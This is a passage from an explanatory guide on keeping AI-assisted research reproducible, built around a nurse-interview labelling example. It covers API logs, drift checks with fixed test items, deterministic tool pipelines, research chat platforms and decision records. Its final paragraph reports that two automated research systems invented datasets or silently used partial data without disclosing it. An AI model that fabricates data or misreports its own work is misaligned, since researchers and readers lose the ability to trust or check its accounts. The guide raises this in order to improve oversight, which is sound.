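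After the correction, the choice between open and closed models mainly affects how precise the estimate is. With a tenth of the tweets labelled by hand, the 95% confidence interval was 0.30 wide with the best set-up and 0.46 with the worst. Combining the three open-weight models worked better than the best single set-up at every sample size up to half of the tweets. But the hand labels alone gave an interval 0.25 wide, which the combination only about matched, so the models saved the researcher no work on this dataset.

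A researcher can also misuse a baseline by trying several open models and reporting only the one that agrees with her closed model. That agreement means very little, and readers can't see the other results. She should name the open model and its prompt before she looks at any results, and publish its figures even if they contradict the closed model's.

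## Whether saved outputs and logged settings solve the problem

Researchers can't keep a closed model's weights, but they can keep everything they sent to it and everything it returned. Baltes and colleagues compare publishing such a record to publishing interview transcripts. The record stays readable after the vendor retires the model, but how far it can replace the model depends on what the researchers recorded and what others want to check.

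### What a complete log contains

Suppose the nurse researcher had coded her excerpts through an API in February, sending one excerpt per request. The table shows what a full log of one request would contain and whether she could have got the same information from a chat window. The values are invented.

| Entry | Example | Available in a chat window? |
|---|---|---|
| Time | February 10, 2026, 14:05:31 UTC | Yes, if she notes it |
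| Access route | OpenAI's API, called directly from her own script | Yes |
| Model requested | gpt-4.1 | Only a product name |
| Model returned | gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | No |
| Fingerprint | A short code, if the vendor supplies one | No |
| Prompts | Her instructions and excerpt 412, word for word | Hers, but not the vendor's |
| Settings | Temperature 0, limit of 200 tokens | Rarely |
| Files | The codebook, with its checksum | The file, but not which passages the product passed to the model |
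| Tool calls | None | Sometimes, in part |
| Raw answer | "Workload; conflict with managers" | Yes, if she saves it before editing |
| Reason the answer ended | "stop" | No |

The last entry, the reason the answer ended, is easy to overlook. According to OpenAI's *Chat*, a reference page for its API, it is "stop" for a normal ending, "length" if the answer reached the token limit, and "content_filter" if a filter removed text. If she had sent twenty excerpts at once and the answer had been cut off after the seventeenth, someone reading only the spreadsheet might take the three missing labels for "not workload". Google Cloud's *GenerateContentResponse* lists more specific reasons, including one for answers that may contain sensitive personal information, as answers about interviews easily could.

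OpenAI's *Create chat completion* lists the information the API automatically returns with each answer, including an identifier, the time, the model name and the number of tokens. Researchers can also attach up to 16 notes of their own to a request, such as the excerpt number and codebook version. But OpenAI has marked the fingerprint and the seed as deprecated, so new studies shouldn't rely on either.

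The returned model name can also be uninformative. In OpenAI's example, the request specifies gpt-6-astra and the response returns the same undated name. Firebase, Google's toolkit for app developers, returns "unknown-model-version" if Google's servers don't specify a version.

A short script can save the outputs and settings as it runs. The protocol in *Same Prompt, Different Answer* does this with less than 1% overhead.

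If the model uses tools, the researcher needs a second kind of record. Baltes and colleagues distinguish the interaction log, which contains the prompts and answers, from the runtime trace, which lists every tool call in order, with what the model sent and what came back. Users of commercial agents often see only the final answer.

### What the nurse researcher's log makes possible

The saved answers are enough to repeat the analysis, including the correction based on hand labels. Re-running the logged requests requires the original model, which only the vendor can supply.

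Raw answers can also reveal mistakes that aren't visible in the spreadsheet. Suppose that in 10 of her 50 batches she pasted the labels one row too low, so that each excerpt got its neighbour's label. If leavers and stayers were randomly mixed, a fifth of the labels would be unrelated to the nurse's group. Shares of 51% among leavers and 25% among stayers would appear as about 48% and 28%. The overall share would still be about 38%, so nothing would look wrong. A colleague who compared the spreadsheet with the raw answers would notice the shift at once.

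The colleague could also question how she turned answers into labels. If 30 of the 380 answers she counted as "workload" read "possibly workload", excluding them would lower her figure to 35%. Her claim that more than a third of the excerpts mention workload would still be true.

The log is most useful when a later model codes the same excerpts, because a researcher can then compare the two sets of labels one by one:

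| | Later model: workload | Later model: not workload | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged answer: workload | 350 | 30 | 380 |
| Logged answer: not workload | 80 | 540 | 620 |
| Total | 430 | 570 | 1,000 |

With only the totals, the researcher would see a rise from 38% to 43%, with a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points if she treated the two sets as separate samples. Because she also knows that 110 labels changed, she can calculate a smaller standard error of √110 ÷ 1,000, or about 1 point.

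She can also read just the 110 excerpts on which the two models disagree, instead of all 1,000. Suppose she decides that 60 of the 80 added labels are right and that 10 of the 30 dropped labels should have stayed. The share becomes (350 + 60 + 10) ÷ 1,000, or 42%, so her published 38% was probably too low. This assumes that the models are right wherever they agree, which she can check only by hand-labeling a random sample.

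### What the log can't replace

She can't code new excerpts with the old model because it is gone. Suppose she interviews more nurses in 2027 and the later model marks 47% of the new excerpts as mentioning workload, 9 points more than her published 38%. The later model marks 43% of the old excerpts, so mentions of workload rose by only about 4 points. She can make this comparison because she kept the old excerpts.

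She also cannot find out how the original model would have responded to a different prompt. A reviewer may ask whether the 38% depends on her rule that complaints about night shifts count as workload, but the log contains only labels made under that rule. She can try another rule on a later model, but any difference in the result could come from the rule, the model or both. She should therefore test alternative rules while the original model is still available.

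A log doesn't prove which model answered. The model name in a response is only the vendor's statement, and Google's responses didn't reveal its switch from gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. The log is also a text file, so the researcher could edit it or delete unwelcome runs. If she publishes a checksum of the file on the day she finishes, others can confirm that she hasn't changed it since, but not that the answers came from the model she names. The vendor could show which model produced each answer by adding a digital signature to it.

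Baltes and colleagues tell reviewers that testing an opaque product is a valid contribution, but that authors must fully disclose their scientific instruments. That rule is hard for the interview study to meet, because the chatbot was the researcher's instrument and even a perfect log would not include the vendor's system prompt.

### Sending the same test items on a schedule

A log of the main study can't easily show whether the service changed partway through, because each excerpt is different. The researcher can check for changes by sending a fixed set of test items at regular intervals. The intervals should be short, according to *GUEST* (Kitchenham, Pizard and colleagues, 2026), a set of guidelines for using AI in literature reviews. Vendors announce new models, but they can change filters, system prompts and how they process uploaded files daily or even hourly without notice.

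Suppose the nurse researcher codes 100 excerpts a day for ten days. Each morning she also sends the same 40 test excerpts, which are not part of the study. On the first day she sends them several times and finds that two runs usually disagree on one "workload" label. From the second day to the sixth, at most two labels differ from the first day's. On the seventh day nine differ, and about as many differ on each later day. The service must have changed between the sixth and seventh mornings. She can recode the excerpts from the sixth day onward, since the change may have come during the sixth day's coding, or report the two periods separately.

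A smaller change would take longer to detect. If the number of differing labels rose from one a day to three, we would need several such days in a row for good evidence of a change. Daily questions can show quite precisely when a change happened. Vasilyev's, for example, showed which day Mistral moved his account to a new version.

Her test items need to include some borderline excerpts, whose labels are likely to change first, and some about self-harm or stolen medication, which would reveal a new filter. She should keep memory off, because Kitchenham and colleagues warn that a tool that often sees the same test material may store it and answer from memory instead of doing the task. She has to begin on the first day, because nobody can collect the earlier answers afterwards.

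### Letting a program do the analysis

Researchers can also give the model less to do. In *It's not the Language Model, it's the Tool*, Adamidis, Katrisioti and colleagues (2026) describe an approach they call typed mediation, in which a language model chooses a program and its inputs, and the program does the analysis the same way every time. A schema, or strict specification, lists the inputs the program accepts, and the system rejects any call that doesn't match.

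Their main example comes from a materials science laboratory in Crete, where a doctoral student shines light of increasing power on thin semiconductor films and measures the light they emit. To find out how she analysed the data, the team asked her 30 questions over two sessions. Seven of her answers contradicted the first version of the program. For instance, she used a different curve to fit the peaks and accepted poorer fits than the team had assumed. None of this was written down. The finished program has 22 functions. It reduced about two weeks of manual work to minutes, and its main result matched hers to within 0.02.

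That result is the exponent b in the formula I = aPᵇ, where I is the intensity of the emitted light and P is the power. At b = 1, doubling the power doubles the light. Adamidis and colleagues gave the same data and the same plain-language request to their own system and to three commercial chatbots, four times each:

| System | Valid runs | Range of b | Largest spread in measured intensity | Average time |
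|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their tool | 4 of 4 | 1.025 | Under 0.01% | 34 seconds |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 of 4 | 0.899–1.000 | 54.8% | 4 min 21 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 of 4 | 1.001–1.025 | 30.1% | 5 min 15 s |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | About 0.24 | Not applicable | 1 min 50 s |

Doubling the power multiplies the light by 2.03 if the exponent b is 1.025, and by 1.86 if it is 0.899. GPT-5.5 found one peak in its first run and two in the others, and it changed how it subtracted the background. Gemini missed a unit conversion every time. Claude analysed the wrong peak in most runs, although its exponents look the most reassuring of the three. A final number close to the right one is therefore weak evidence that the analysis was sound.

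The comparison favours the tool because its developers had built the student's method into it, while the chatbots were given only a short request that didn't spell the method out. A chatbot with the full method in its prompt, or a saved script from one good run, might have done much better. Adamidis and colleagues tested only one dataset at one time, and they don't claim that chatbots that write their own code can never give reproducible results.

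The design does make a study less dependent on a vendor. They divide the variation in the result into two parts:

**total variation = variation in how the model calls the program + variation in the program's own output**

The second part is almost zero: one run differed in the fifth decimal place of one number. The first is small if the schema leaves the model few choices. Adamidis and colleagues cite another team's tests, in which three models chose the same tools every time, even at the highest temperature. If that holds generally, a later model could replace a retired one without changing the results. But a fixed method can be wrong every time, so somebody still has to check it. Other laboratories would also need the licensed software that the tool operates, which runs on a single workstation.

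In the interview study, this approach suits the calculations but not the labelling, which requires judgment. A program could require the model to specify whether it is counting excerpts or nurses before comparing leavers with stayers, and the log would then need to include only that call.

### Research platforms in place of consumer products

If participants talk to the chatbot, the researcher can't run the whole study as a program, but she can avoid the consumer product. *Cloze* (Flathers, Cipriani and Torous, 2026) presents an open-source platform for studying conversations between people and AI in mental health. Participants see an ordinary chat window, so that an unfamiliar design doesn't affect how they behave. Researchers choose the model, instructions, settings and schedule of conversations. The platform records every message with the model version, prompt configuration and time.

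Cloze assembles the system prompt from layers when a conversation starts. The researchers can't remove some layers, such as the instructions for a crisis, but they can write others, such as the chatbot's persona. Unlike the user of a chat product, they can see every layer the platform adds.

Such a platform mainly solves the problem of hidden instructions. Cloze can connect to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but those vendors can still change or withdraw them. A screenshot in the paper shows a participant's conversation running on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI scheduled for shutdown four months after the paper appeared. Cloze also works with open-weight models on an institution's own computers, which keeps the model unchanged and participants' messages inside the institution. Cloze is at an early stage, with one study of a training exercise under way at a Boston hospital.

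### Recording the choices that AI shaped

A log of 1,000 labelling requests leaves out some of the most important decisions, which are made before labelling starts. Suppose the nurse researcher asked a chatbot to help draft the codebook, and it suggested treating "understaffing" as part of "workload". She agreed, which raised the workload share from 30% to 38%. The labelling log would not show that the idea came from the chatbot or that she had considered an alternative.

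Trattner (2026) argues in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure* that journals ask whether researchers used AI but not which choices it shaped. This omission matters more now that AI systems help researchers decide what to study. Trattner proposes that researchers keep a short record of these choices as they work so that others can check them. In the interview study, an entry might read: "February 3. The chatbot suggested merging understaffing with workload. Accepted, because nurses rarely separate the two. Alternative: keep both labels."

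Papers seem to leave out much of how language models shaped the research. UC OSPO Network's *who did the thinking* describes a review of 547 environmental science papers that used language models. The papers routinely named the model but almost never recorded which methods it had suggested, or which suggestions the researchers had accepted, rejected or revised. The reviewers promote their own recording protocol, TRACE, so they have an interest in the problem. DADR's *Data Analysis Decision Records* describes a file format, also called DADR, in which researchers write down each decision about the analysis. Software then checks whether the code follows those decisions.

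Some scholars think journals already ask for too much. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Back to Basics* (2026), demanding and vague disclosure rules have made researchers less open while doing little for reproducibility. *Against mandatory prompt disclosure in AI-assisted scholarship* says that even modest use of a chatbot during a writing project can produce hundreds of prompts. Finding, formatting and redacting them may take many hours, and some otherwise honest researchers may decide not to mention the AI at all.

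This objection is strong for conversations that help with writing, but much weaker for labelling, where a script can produce the log automatically. Trattner's record avoids most of the work because it contains a few decisions instead of every prompt. In its draft for a global standard, the International Science Council (2026) similarly wants the effort of disclosure to be proportionate, with a distinction between minor help and AI that replaces a researcher's own decisions.

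A decision record can include only the choices the researcher notices. If the chatbot left understaffing out when it drafted the codebook, without telling her, she would not know to record the omission.

### Privacy, terms and volume

The nurse researcher can't publish her log as it is, because it contains interviews in which nurses criticise their employers. She could publish only the excerpt numbers and labels, which would let others recalculate the 38% but not judge whether any label was right. She could also remove names and workplaces afterwards, marking the changes clearly as Baltes and colleagues ask. But the published excerpts would then differ from the text the model received, and sending them again might give different labels. It would be better to remove the identifying details before the first request, so that she can share exactly what she sent. For interviews that remain recognisable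 even without names, an archive could give access only to approved researchers.

Vendors limit what researchers can save. Kitchenham and colleagues note that the major commercial chatbots usually hide their internal reasoning, partly to keep competitors from using it. The vendor's terms may also forbid saving chat-window conversations automatically, as Wang and colleagues warned about their own tool.

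AI agents can produce far more material than anyone will read. Baltes and colleagues mention a public dataset of 120 agent runs that contains 2,822 interactions with a model, or about 24 per run. At that rate, the 60,000 attempts in Bjarnason and colleagues' study of coding agents would have produced about 1.4 million interactions.

The files grow further because each API request usually includes the whole conversation so far. If each of 24 steps adds 2,000 tokens, the requests contain 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 24) = 600,000 tokens in total, but only 48,000 of them are new. Storing each piece of text once makes the log less than a tenth of the size. Baltes and colleagues also recommend an open, documented format, so that other researchers can search the traces by computer. For tests of agents, they ask only for traces of representative runs.

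Leaving out the rest can hide problems that show up only in the traces. *The more you automate, the less you see* examined two systems that carry out research and write the papers themselves. Both tended to invent datasets or use only part of the data they had been given, without reporting this in their papers. A reader with only the paper could not have discovered either problem. Researchers who choose which traces to publish should choose them at random, since the most presentable runs are the least likely to contain such problems.
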